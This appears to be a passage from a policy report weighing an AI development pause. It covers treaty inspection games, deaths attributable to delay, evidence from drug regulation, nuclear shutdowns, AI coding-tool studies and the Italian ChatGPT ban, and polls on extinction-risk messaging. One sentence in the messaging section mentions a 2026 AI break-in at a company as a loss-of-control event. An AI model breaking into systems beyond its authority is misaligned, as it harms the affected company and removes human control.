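If the leading country halts, a follower takes longer to catch up than the size of the lead suggests. The follower initially gets about 81% of its progress from the leader's ideas, and those run out as it catches up, so it needs 12 months to close a six-month gap. But compute keeps growing during the pause, so a country that starts cheating after one year needs only 8.6 months to catch up, and one that starts after two years needs only 5.7, even though the visible gap hasn't changed.

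Gan then works out how much inspection an agreement needs. He assigns a country a payoff of 2.5 if both countries keep the pause, 1 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats and the other doesn't respond in time. A country caught in time ends up in the race and gets 1. If the chance of catching it is 32%, the expected payoff from cheating is 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as complying. So fairly weak inspection is enough to deter a government that calculates this way.

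As the catch-up time shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to keep that 32% chance, which costs more. A country gains 1.5 from a pause instead of a race, so it won't spend more than that on monitoring. In the example, the cost exceeds this limit once the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, nearly 19 months into the pause.

| Change to the example | Last month in which both countries would still agree |
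| --- | --- |
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | They never agree |
| A country needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Both countries verifiably do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The countries start level, and a year's progress is decisive | 12.4 |

The AI 2040 plan includes a five-year pause, much longer than any of these. Gan's dates come from payoffs and monitoring costs that he chose for illustration, so they can't show that a five-year pause would fail. But they suggest that inspections that are adequate when a treaty is signed would not stay adequate, and that the treaty should require detection to get faster each year.

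Freezing compute would be a more direct remedy. In Gan's model, the catch-up time shrinks only because compute grows, so it would stay the same if both countries also stopped adding chips. Counting chips is therefore more valuable than it first appears, although better algorithms would still shorten the catch-up time.

Deterring a calculating government is also a lower standard than catching one that cheats. With a 32% chance of detection, a country that cheats anyway succeeds about two times in three. To reduce its chance of success to one in ten, inspectors would have to work about three and a half times as fast as either country would be willing to pay for, even on the first day. A government seriously worried about a secret superintelligence would probably want the higher standard. Gan counts the money spent on monitoring but not the military secrets that inspectors might learn.

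Deterrence also requires the other country to be willing to restart the race, which is doubtful if a race is likely to kill everyone. When Gan puts his scenario's 80% risk of catastrophe into the game, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart the race in response to cheating during the first six months. The threat becomes believable only once safety research has made a race more survivable, and both countries would support the agreement only from about month 6 to month 10. If the risk at full speed is 25%, the threat is believable from the start, but avoiding the race is worth so much less that the agreement lasts only a few days at the same monitoring cost.

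All of this assumes that a temporary lead is worth having. In Gan's example, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the paused leader, but the leader restarts after 36 months and still reaches the final level of capability first. Cheating therefore helps a country only if it can use its lead in the meantime, perhaps for a military advantage. If only reaching the final level first mattered, the follower would have much less reason to cheat and the leader less reason to fear it.

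## What delay has cost where it was measured

The models above assume the benefits of AI. Opponents of delay often rely on a simpler figure, the 170,000 deaths a day that Bostrom cites, or about 62 million a year.

The count of 62 million deaths a year is accurate. Ritchie and Mathieu (2023), in *How many people die and how many are born each year?*, put deaths in 2025 at 63 million. But the count includes deaths from every cause. A year's delay would cause 62 million deaths only if AI eventually prevented all of them, including murders and car crashes, and if the delay made every cure arrive exactly a year later.

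### A break-even sum

Suppose AI would eventually avert a share *a* of deaths, and a one-year delay in AI postpones that benefit by a fraction *f* of a year. The delay then results in 62 million × *f* × *a* additional deaths.

Slow adoption doesn't by itself make this number smaller. Suppose AI would avert 10% of deaths in its first year of use, 20% in its second, and so on, up to all of them in its tenth. Starting a year late would lower the share averted by ten percentage points in each of those ten years, which adds up to one full year's deaths. The fraction *f* falls below 1 only if something else, such as a shortage of hospitals, also holds up the benefits and people keep working to fix it during the delay.

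Extinction would kill all of the about 8.2 billion people now alive, so lowering its chance by one percentage point saves 82 million lives in expectation. A year's delay breaks even if it lowers that chance by (62/82) × *f* × *a* percentage points, or about 0.75 × *f* × *a*. The values in this table are only illustrations.

| *f* | *a* | Lives lost through a year's delay | Fall in extinction risk that makes up for them |
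| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 62 million | 0.75 points |
| 1 | 0.5 | 31 million | 0.38 points |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 6.2 million | 0.075 points |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 620,000 | 0.0075 points |

Delay could still be justified even on the top row's figures. For someone who puts the risk at 5%, like the median researcher in the survey Bengio cites, a year's extra safety work would need to remove about 15% of the risk. At Scott Alexander's 33%, it would need to remove a little over 2% of the risk. On the third row's figures, someone who puts the risk at 5% would need it to remove only 1.5% of the risk. But if the risk doesn't fall during the year, the delay only loses lives.

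The calculation counts deaths, but some deaths take away many more years of life than others. Suppose medicine gave each person it saved ten more years, while extinction took 40 from the average person. Measured in years of life, the break-even fall in risk would be a quarter as large, or 0.19 points times *f* times *a*. If AI ended ageing, either kind of death would take away centuries of life, and the multiplier would return to about 0.75.

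Pain, disability and poverty are also missing. Including them would make delay look more harmful, as would including any pandemic or war that AI could have prevented. Counting people not yet born would have the opposite effect, and probably a much larger one.

People have measured the losses from caution in older fields and the effects of existing AI models, but nobody has measured *f* or *a* for superintelligence.

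### Drug approval after 1962

Medicine has the longest record of delay for safety. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, the drug thalidomide caused birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly outside the United States. Congress responded in 1962 by requiring companies to prove that a new drug worked before selling it. Until then, companies only had to show that a drug was safe, and they could start selling it after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected.

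The economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known estimate of the cost in 1973, in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*. About 41 new drugs a year reached the American market from 1951 to 1962, compared with about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman used the earlier relationship between market size and the number of new drugs to predict how many would have appeared without the law, and attributed nearly the whole drop to the law. He found little sign that it had kept useless drugs away from patients. He concluded that, on balance, the law hurt patients about as much as a 5–10% tax on medicines would.

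There are good reasons to doubt that the law did all this. The number of new drugs had started to fall before 1962, and it also fell in Britain, though by less. Counting new drugs gives a breakthrough the same weight as a copy of an existing pill. Peltzman also judged drugs' usefulness largely by whether demand for them held up, but doctors often can't tell without a trial whether a drug works.

In 1992 Congress sped up drug reviews by letting the FDA charge companies fees to hire more reviewers and by setting deadlines for its decisions. Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that the faster reviews saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated the harm from drugs that companies submitted in the same period and later withdrew for safety reasons, and their extreme upper bound was 56,000 years of life lost. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues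 found in the same year that drugs the agency approved just before a deadline had safety problems more often than drugs it approved at other times. The speed therefore did some harm, although by Philipson's estimates the benefit was greater.

Patients gained from the 1992 change because officials read drug applications sooner. Companies still had to show that a drug worked, and the standard of proof was no lower. Anyone who wants a licence for frontier models could take this as a reason for hiring enough staff to review applications on time, since the harm from a 60-day legal wait depends a good deal on whether it really lasts 60 days.

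If each person saved lived ten more years, 310,000 years of life would be 31,000 lives saved over several years in one country. That is far fewer than 62 million, but those were ordinary drugs that nobody expected to end ageing. Studies of approved drugs also miss any that companies never tried to develop because approval looked too expensive.

### Nuclear shutdowns in Japan and Germany

After the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011, Japan stopped its nuclear reactors and burned imported fossil fuels instead, which raised electricity prices by different amounts in different regions. The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi used those differences to estimate how much less electricity people consumed, and how many more died in cold weather because they heated their homes less. In 21 large cities with 28% of Japan's population, they attributed at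 least 1,280 deaths from 2011 to 2014 to the higher prices.

Cato Institute's *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, a brief on this research, compares those deaths with the accident's estimated 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and projected 130 from radiation. The accident's total of 1,362 is slightly more than the deaths in the cities. The claim that the shutdown killed more people within four years than the accident did therefore depends on extrapolating from the cities to the whole country, which gives about 4,600 deaths. The claim may well be right, but small towns differ from big cities in climate, residents' ages and how people heat their homes.

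A bigger problem is that comparing the two death tolls is the wrong way to decide whether to shut the reactors. Shutting them could only save people whom future accidents would have killed, and neither toll counts them. Some of the harm also came from how Japan handled the shutdown. The shutdown deaths happened because heating got more expensive, so the government might have prevented many of them by subsidising winter electricity for old people.

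Germany closed more than half of its nuclear capacity after the same accident. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019) found that coal-fired power and net imports replaced most of the lost electricity. They put the cost to society at about $12 billion a year, more than 70% of it from deaths due to air pollution. Toulouse School of Economics' *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany* gives the toll as 1,100 extra deaths a year. The researchers combined the change in each power plant's output with the number of people living nearby and estimates of how harmful the pollution is. At the $7.9 million they placed on a life, 1,100 deaths come to $8.7 billion.

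In the published version, which has the same title, Jarvis and his co-authors (2022) lower the total to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year. They used hourly data on power plants and a machine-learning model to estimate what each plant would have produced without the closures. The wide range shows how much the total depends on assumptions about plants that might have run and on the monetary value placed on a life. Most of the cost still comes from air pollution. The count of 1,100 deaths may be too low because it leaves out people in neighbouring countries who breathed the same polluted air. A later preprint, *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, covers all 17 reactors closed since 2011 and also finds that the closures increased carbon emissions.

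Unlike the Japanese comparison, the German study addresses the right question, which is whether avoiding accidents justified the harm from the closures. Jarvis and his co-authors say policymakers would have to significantly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to conclude that it did. A rough check supports them. To offset 1,100 deaths a year, the closures would have had to prevent an accident as deadly as Fukushima about every 15 months, or one ten times as deadly about every 12 years. This leaves out an accident's damage to land and its financial cost, but the gap in deaths is large.

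Germany is the best evidence for the first section's hidden-loss claim, that vivid fears make people overlook losses from caution. The Fukushima accident was widely known, but death records don't show which deaths from air pollution resulted from the nuclear phase-out. The researchers who studied the phase-out suspect that this kind of bias played a part, and they want governments to tell people more about air pollution.

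How far this applies to AI depends on what people use instead. Germany replaced reactors with coal, which was already killing people. If a government delays a new AI model, people mostly keep using the previous one, which does them no comparable harm, and they lose whatever benefit the new model would have added. Reactors also had decades of operating history from which to estimate the chance of an accident, but no such record exists for superintelligence.

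### How much better software tools have delivered

AI has advanced furthest in software, so the improvement should be easiest to see there. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, and used Microsoft's internal data to see when each one started using an AI tool. They matched each adopter with a similarly active developer in the same calendar week a year earlier, and compared what the two did next.

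The tools came in three generations. Autocomplete suggests code as someone types, a synchronous agent writes and edits code alongside the developer, and an asynchronous agent does a task by itself. With all three, developers made 180% more commits (small sets of saved changes) and worked on 50% more projects, but they put out only 30% more releases (packaged versions that other people can install).

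| Tools in use | Increase in commits |
| --- | --- |
| Autocomplete | 40% |
| With synchronous agents as well | 140% |
| With asynchronous agents as well | 180% |

Releases rose by 10% with autocomplete and by 20% with synchronous agents. Those two gains account for roughly the whole 30% rise, so asynchronous agents, the newest generation, seem to have added many commits but hardly any releases. The estimates are rounded, and developers had had the least time to learn the newest tools. Still, any loss of releases from delaying asynchronous agents by a year would have been hard to detect.

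Demirer and colleagues think people are the bottleneck. Someone has to check the code, decide whether to accept it, and prepare the release. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can stand in for another. At zero, extra code is useless without extra checking. The estimate here is 0.25, which is low. To see what it implies, take one stage of production with two equally important inputs, code *A* and human effort *H*, both starting at 1:

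Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 is 1 − 1/0.25. If AI doubles the amount of code and people work no harder, output *Y* rises by 21%. With unlimited code, it rises by 26%.

People also have to use the software once it's released. In four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores, the researchers looked at the number of new apps and how much people used them in their first three months. The number rose overall, and sharply in Apple's store, but total use of new apps didn't rise in any of the four, and a growing share had almost no users. The new apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them.

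The study doesn't cover software that companies write for their own use. This is a large gap, because companies would probably use an AI programmer there first. The study also compares people who chose to adopt the tools with people who had not. The two groups had followed similar trends beforehand, but adopters may have been heading into a busy year even without the tools.

Another large study found a much smaller effect. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a program to recognise AI-written functions in the code of about 160,000 developers, and estimated that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States. According to the abstract published with their data, *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026), AI use at this level raised quarterly code contributions by 3.6%. That is so far below 180% that the two studies are probably measuring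 different things. The study with the 180% figure follows people who took up particular tools, including the latest agents, while this one starts from how much AI-written code appears in what people publish.

None of this shows that *f* and *a* will stay low. People are a bottleneck only while the checking requires them. A model that could review code, run the company and find the customers would remove that bottleneck, and delaying such a model by a year would cost far more than delaying autocomplete by a year. That model would also be closer to the systems people want to delay.

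### New medicines and the wait for trials

In medicine, testing on people is the slow part. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American trade association, calculated in 2021 that a successful drug took 10.5 years on average to go from its first human trial to approval, and that only about 8% of drugs entering trials were approved.

Delaying AI would do little to delay new drugs only if drug candidates are already queuing for trials. People often cite the length of trials as a reason, but long trials postpone the benefits of AI whether or not anyone slows it down. Suppose every trial takes ten years and anyone with a promising drug can start one at once. A drug that AI designs a year later then reaches patients a year later, so *f* is 1, just as it would be if trials took a week. Now suppose hospitals can run 100 trials a year and 300 good candidates are already waiting. Hospitals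 would stay busy with those candidates through a year without new ones, so *f* is close to zero.

AI could also help the same number of trials produce more successful drugs by choosing candidates that are more likely to work. In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), Madura Jayatunga and colleagues found that AI-discovered drugs passed the first phase, which mainly tests safety, 80–90% of the time, well above the historical average. About 40% passed the second phase, which usually gives the first real indication of whether a drug works, and that rate is roughly normal. The sample was small, so the second figure could easily change. This evidence suggests that AI had become good at designing molecules that people can tolerate, but it was less clear whether it could pick effective ones.

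One of the more advanced examples is rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring of the lungs. The company Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein to target and to design the molecule. In a trial that *Nature Medicine* published in 2025, 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by about 98 millilitres in the group on the highest dose and fell by about 20 in the placebo group. The result is promising, but each group had fewer than 20 people, and 12 weeks is too short to tell whether the drug helps patients live longer.

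The drug also shows why trial results are a poor guide to current AI. Insilico started the project around 2019, so a result from 2025 reflects tools that are now very old. If the models of 2026 are much better at finding medicines, the trials that prove it will mostly finish in the 2030s. Until then, the data will be consistent with predictions of many cures as well as predictions of few.

Superintelligence might also predict a drug's effects so well that most trials became unnecessary. The queue would then vanish, and *f* would be close to 1. Regulators would have to agree to skip those trials, and after thalidomide they might require a lot of evidence first.

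### Taking away a model people already use

A government can delay AI in two quite different ways, by holding back new models or by withdrawing ones that people already use. The clearest measurements of the effects of delay come from a withdrawal.

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns on 1 April 2023 and lifted the ban late that month. Because the ban was sudden and applied only to Italy, researchers could compare Italians with people in neighbouring countries before and after it.

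Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, measured the effect of Italy's ChatGPT ban within weeks. They compared more than 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France, and reported that Italian developers' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. Searches for tools for bypassing internet blocks rose at the same time, and Kreitmeir and Raschky suspected that developers had spent those days trying to regain access.

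The "half" refers to releases, which only 2.4% of the developers made on a typical day. Among developers who listed an employer or other organisation, that share fell by 1.2 percentage points. Their other measures of output did not change significantly, and neither did any measure for developers without a listed organisation.

The same economists then replaced the paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which covers over 36,000 users, adds Spain, and compares four working days before the ban with four after it. Overall, the ban had no significant effect on how much Italians produced, although they closed about a third fewer issues (reports of bugs and other tasks on a project). People with newer accounts did more. They were about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two working days of the ban, and projects accepted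 more of their changes. One possible reason is that ChatGPT had been giving beginners wrong answers they couldn't spot. The economists also allow that it may just have distracted them.

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, object that four days is too short a period to study, because software takes weeks to design, write and test. They followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week ban until four weeks after it. Losing ChatGPT cut output by 6.4% and the use of new programming languages by 8.4%. When it came back, developers reviewed and discussed one another's work 9.6% more. Beginners lost the most output, the opposite of what the shorter study had found.

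Both findings could be true if beginners do better for a few days without a distracting tool and then get stuck. But the studies also define output and experience differently. The four-day study makes an immediate loss of more than about 4% in daily activity unlikely, while the longer one found a 6.4% loss over a month. Together, they suggest that the ban reduced output slightly and that the first headline figure of 50% was far too high.

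Finance shows a similar pattern. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, compared Italian analysts with foreign ones covering the same companies. The Italians issued fewer earnings forecasts during the ban. Forecasts also became less accurate, and the gap between buying and selling prices for shares widened, which usually means investors know less.

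All these figures understate the effect of a complete withdrawal. Italians could still use rival chatbots and GitHub's coding assistant, and they could get back to ChatGPT in minutes through a virtual private network. ChatGPT had also been available to them for only four months.

People rely on these tools far more now. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), researchers asked frequent users in South Korea to go without language models for four working days and keep a diary. Ten completed the study, and the researchers excluded an eleventh for breaking the rules. Participants put tasks off, accepted worse writing and misjudged how long tasks would take. One junior developer called himself "a developer who can't even catch a bug". Another participant said she wouldn't have joined if she'd had a coding assignment that week.

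Going without the chatbot also had advantages. Several participants understood their work better or felt that it was their own, and two found colleagues more helpful than the chatbot. A study of ten young, heavy users with no comparison group can't show how much a country would lose if the tool were withdrawn, but it does suggest that the loss grows as people stop practising the skills the tool replaces. No estimate from 2023 could capture that growth.

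### Holding back the next model

A slowdown in new models leaves these users with the tools they have, which can reduce their output much less than taking those tools away. If Demirer's estimates applied equally well in reverse, losing all three generations of coding tools would cut these users' commits by about 64% and their releases by about 23%, before counting any lost skills. If they had kept the first two generations and never received the third, they would have made about 14% fewer commits than with all three, and almost as many releases.

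Existing models would probably also keep getting more useful during a slowdown. Firms would still be learning where to use them, and the people who check code or run trials could catch up with what AI already produces. For a year or two, these gains might make up for much of what a new model would have added. They would make up for less over a decade, because the easy uses would run out. They would not help people with a disease that only a much more capable system could cure, who would suffer the full harm of the delay even if the average loss looked small.

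A rule's wording determines which of these losses people face. A ban on training runs above some size withdraws no model already in use. Recalling a model that turned out to be dangerous would disrupt the work of everyone who had built around it, so stopping such a model before release would do less harm. Some rules that sound like slowdowns would also take services away. The schedule Gan modelled, for example, gives customers no compute for 30 months. By contrast, when Anthropic delayed its next model, its customers kept the models they already had.

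## What experiments and polls show about warnings

Warnings of catastrophe might make people too willing to accept losses from delaying AI, or make them care less about the harm AI already does. The best-known experiments test the second possibility.

### Extinction headlines and present harms

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the University of Zurich political scientists Hoes and Gilardi describe three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first, in February 2024, included 3,000 Americans; the second, in May, included 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, included 4,800 Americans. They recruited everyone through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, and nobody took part twice.

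Hoes and Gilardi assigned each participant to one of four groups. One group read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI threatening humanity's survival. A second read about present dangers such as discrimination and misinformation, and a third read about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* to keep the writing consistent.

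Participants then rated statements about existential risks, present harms and benefits. In February, they rated how likely AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi worried that this mixed up likelihood and impact, so in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. In June they asked all of these questions. The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed people's average ratings.

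| What people rated | Scale | February | May | June |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 (significant) | – | +0.25 (significant) |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–5 | +0.18 (significant) | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

"Significant" here means statistically significant after correcting for many tests. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, enough that a few would look true by chance without the correction.

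A rise of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 in every 100 readers moving up one point on the five-point scale. A few headlines made people somewhat more inclined to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, and no rating of present harms fell significantly.

The drop of 0.42 points on a ten-point scale in May comes closest to showing distraction. Its corrected P value was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. But in June, more people answered the same question and the rating rose slightly. Judging by the June P value, a true fall of more than about 0.2 points looks unlikely. The average change across the two months, weighted by sample size, is a fall of about 0.1 points.

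Hoes and Gilardi found that people thought existential harm from AI much less likely than present harm, but rated the impact of the two about equally. They conclude that people are much more concerned about present harms. A blog post about the study, *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes*, notes that people may think extinction is less likely without being less concerned about it.

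The more serious limitation is that people can rate several risks highly without choosing which to act on, and distraction is about that choice. Someone can give both extinction and biased hiring software eight out of ten, then write to a senator about only one of them. Hoes and Gilardi did measure whether people would sign a petition for responsible AI development, and in May they also asked about support for AI policies, but the main article doesn't include those results.

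Reading five headlines once is also very different from reading the news for years, and paid survey participants don't set a legislature's agenda, a foundation's budget or a newspaper's front page. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. The experiments also did not test the hidden-loss claim. Participants rated AI's benefits, but nobody asked them what would be lost if those benefits came later.

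A commenter on the blog post pointed out that the reverse effect needs a separate test, because worry about bias or jobs might make people take extinction less seriously. Results from the group that read about present harms could provide that test, but the article's text gives effect sizes only for the extinction headlines. The post's author thinks something like this has happened in Washington, where association with AI ethics tainted the word "safety", but offers no data.

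### Legislators, funders and campaigners

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who once made the distraction argument, now says he was wrong. He believes the worry has proved unfounded both for what individuals think and for what coalitions of campaigners achieve. He cites President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI as a case where safety and ethics campaigners benefited from each other's efforts, although they were generally unwilling to work together. The order, issued months after widespread news coverage of extinction warnings, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses.

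In late 2023, an AI governance worker collected other evidence of where attention was going. Google searches for prominent critics of AI's present harms, and for their organisations, mostly held steady or rose after that spring's warnings. Funding also continued. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, roughly four times as much per year.

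The same analysis used a statistical model to separate interest in extinction from general interest in AI. When searches about extinction rose by one standard deviation (a typical swing), searches for the League rose by 0.3 standard deviations and searches about copyright fell by the same amount. Most other effects were indistinguishable from zero.

This evidence is weak, as the analyst admits. The model assumes that only general interest in AI drives both kinds of search at once, but a televised argument between the two camps would also drive both. Foundations can take months to approve a grant, so an award in August may reflect decisions from before the warnings. Attention to present harms could also have grown, but less than it would have without the talk of extinction. The analyst felt closer to the people who worry about extinction, though anyone can check the search and grant data.

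At least one event suggests that attention to extinction risk crowded out other concerns about AI. At the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four round tables on risk covered subjects related to extinction. The organisers said existing international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines each premise of the distraction argument and finds the argument largely unsupported, because attention to immediate concerns has held steady or grown. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the question as unsettled for institutions, and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas make documented harms less visible. Both could be right, because when total attention to AI is growing fast, present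 harms can receive more attention each year but a smaller share of the total.

### Whether warnings win support for rules

Campaigners care more about whether a warning makes people want regulation. In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson, who hopes to build a mass movement, describes a pilot study in which 100 people spent about three minutes on material about catastrophic risks. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned and 80% said they were more supportive of federal AI regulation. But these figures rely on people's own accounts of how they had changed, and anyone who has just read a warning can guess which answer the researcher wants.

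*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of 89 people who attended a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026. Their median estimate of the risk rose from 50% before the talk to 70% after it. They had chosen to come, and their initial median was ten times the 5% median among AI researchers in the survey Bengio cites. The study had no comparison group, and one of its authors, Nate Soares, wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence.

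A survey in seven countries, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), asked people whether AI presents "an opportunity or a risk to human society" and how far they agreed that it "requires regulation". People who saw more risk tended to want more regulation. That fits the idea that warnings build support for regulation, but someone who distrusts large companies might see AI as a risk and want it regulated without having heard a warning.

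Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise the public because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage most with issues that affect their own lives. They would prefer campaigners to talk about jobs and children.

A survey of 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 compared 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about extinction came last overall. Among people aged 18 to 24, extinction ranked fourth of the six themes.

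The survey ranked eighteen messages against one another, so even those near the bottom could still be persuasive. It shows that Americans found talk of jobs more compelling than talk of extinction, but not that talk of extinction has no effect. It also didn't record whether anyone later signed a petition or contacted a representative. A strategy built on jobs has a problem, because people in focus groups who cared deeply about jobs rarely connected the threat to politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

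Trippenbach and colleagues work for the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and Blue State, and openly aim to mobilise the public. They also believe that AI could cause extinction, so they had no obvious reason to want messages about extinction to fail. But Seismic had already published research on which everyday worries campaigners could use, so it had some stake in messages about those worries doing better. The survey also came before a 2026 AI break-in at a real company, which may have made loss of control seem less abstract.

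*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* bases its advice on another experiment, which used stories from June 2023. It adds that vividness can go too far, as the television series *Chernobyl* may have done for nuclear power. Germany's experience with closing reactors makes this a serious caveat, because a warning can frighten people and still lead them to a bad policy.

People might support a slowdown less if they heard about the harm it could do. Researchers could test this by giving a random half of a sample a warning and the other half the same warning plus an estimate of the deaths from a year's delay. Wilson and Trippenbach's team tested only the warnings.

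### What people say about slowing down

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reports that about 60% of people in 2023 supported the open letter's call for a six-month pause, while 43% in a YouGov poll were at least somewhat concerned about AI causing human extinction. If the samples were comparable, at least 17% of people wanted a pause without being even somewhat concerned about extinction. They may have been worried about jobs or misinformation, or seen little harm in waiting six months.

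Accounts of the trend since then conflict. Trippenbach and colleagues say concern about losing control of AI has held steady at around 60%, while *extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that it fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Both cite surveys by the Seismic Foundation, but they can't be describing answers to the same question, so neither account is much use without the survey wording.

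*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) reports a 2023 survey in which 1,099 Americans rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with a set of statements. These included "I support government regulation that slows down AI development" and "I support banning the development of artificial general intelligence that is smarter than humans". There were also statements in favour of global bans on sentient AI and on data centres large enough to train AI smarter than humans.

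None of these statements mentions China, medical cures or jobs. Someone who agrees to a global ban hasn't said whether the United States should stop if China carries on, and someone who wants regulation that slows AI hasn't said how long a patient should wait for a treatment. The seven-country survey did include a drawback when it asked whether people's own country should work with others on global problems "even if this reduces" its national sovereignty, but its question on regulating AI didn't mention one.

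Answers about jobs depend heavily on whose jobs the question is about. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 71% of Americans were concerned that AI would permanently put too many people out of work. In a Pew survey of more than 5,200 American workers that year, only 32% thought AI would mean fewer opportunities for themselves. Part of the gap arises because people can be concerned about something they don't expect. Even so, a campaigner could accurately quote one figure and an AI company the other.

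In the 2023 survey that Bengio cites, AI researchers also disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. In July 2026, 1,134 AI company employees petitioned the US government for a way to slow AI. The petition shows that the idea has support inside the industry, but not what share of employees agree, because it counts only those who signed.

Polls give some evidence of whether a legislature could pass a limit and whether voters would tolerate it, but support for a policy is no evidence that it would reduce risk. Most respondents cannot know how productive safety research would be during a pause, and in Gan's model a slowdown without useful safety research makes catastrophe more likely.

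### The November 2026 elections

In an NBC News exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) treats the combined 56% as an apparent mandate to address AI policy, and members of the incoming Congress have since proposed many bills.

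The figure is less impressive beside voters' other concerns. In a CBS News exit poll (2026), roughly nine in ten voters called government corruption a major factor, and about as many said the same of the cost of living. When voters had to pick one issue, the economy came first and the state of democracy second. The NBC question also combined AI and data centres, according to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*, so a voter angry about an electricity bill and one afraid of superintelligence could have given the same answer.

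Voters in ten states also decided 41 local measures on data centres and chose more restriction in 40, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra review of large industrial projects. Other trackers give slightly different totals.

Many of the measures were narrow. Some applied only to sites drawing more than about 25 megawatts, or lasted only for a limited period, such as 180 days. One in Kansas placed a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026). The Ohio cities of Urbana and Hubbard passed outright bans with 76% and 77% of the vote, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*.

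These votes were about data centres, and people had local reasons for opposing them. Jamil Davis, who canvassed in northern Florida, says in Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), first published by Capital B, that people brought up utility bills and data centres "almost every time". The National Law Review lists power, water, noise and land use as the main concerns. Electricity prices had been influencing votes for at least a year. In November 2025, Democrats unseated two Republicans on Georgia's utility commission after Georgia Power's bills had gone up six times in two years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Voters’ Anger at High Electricity Bills and Data Centers* (2025).

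Voters' opinions of AI itself probably mattered too. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most voters think AI does more harm than good, and that these voters oppose having a data centre in their community. Voters who expect AI to help society are more open to one. But the harm voters have in mind could be lost jobs. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres had come to represent both rising energy prices and the fear of being replaced.

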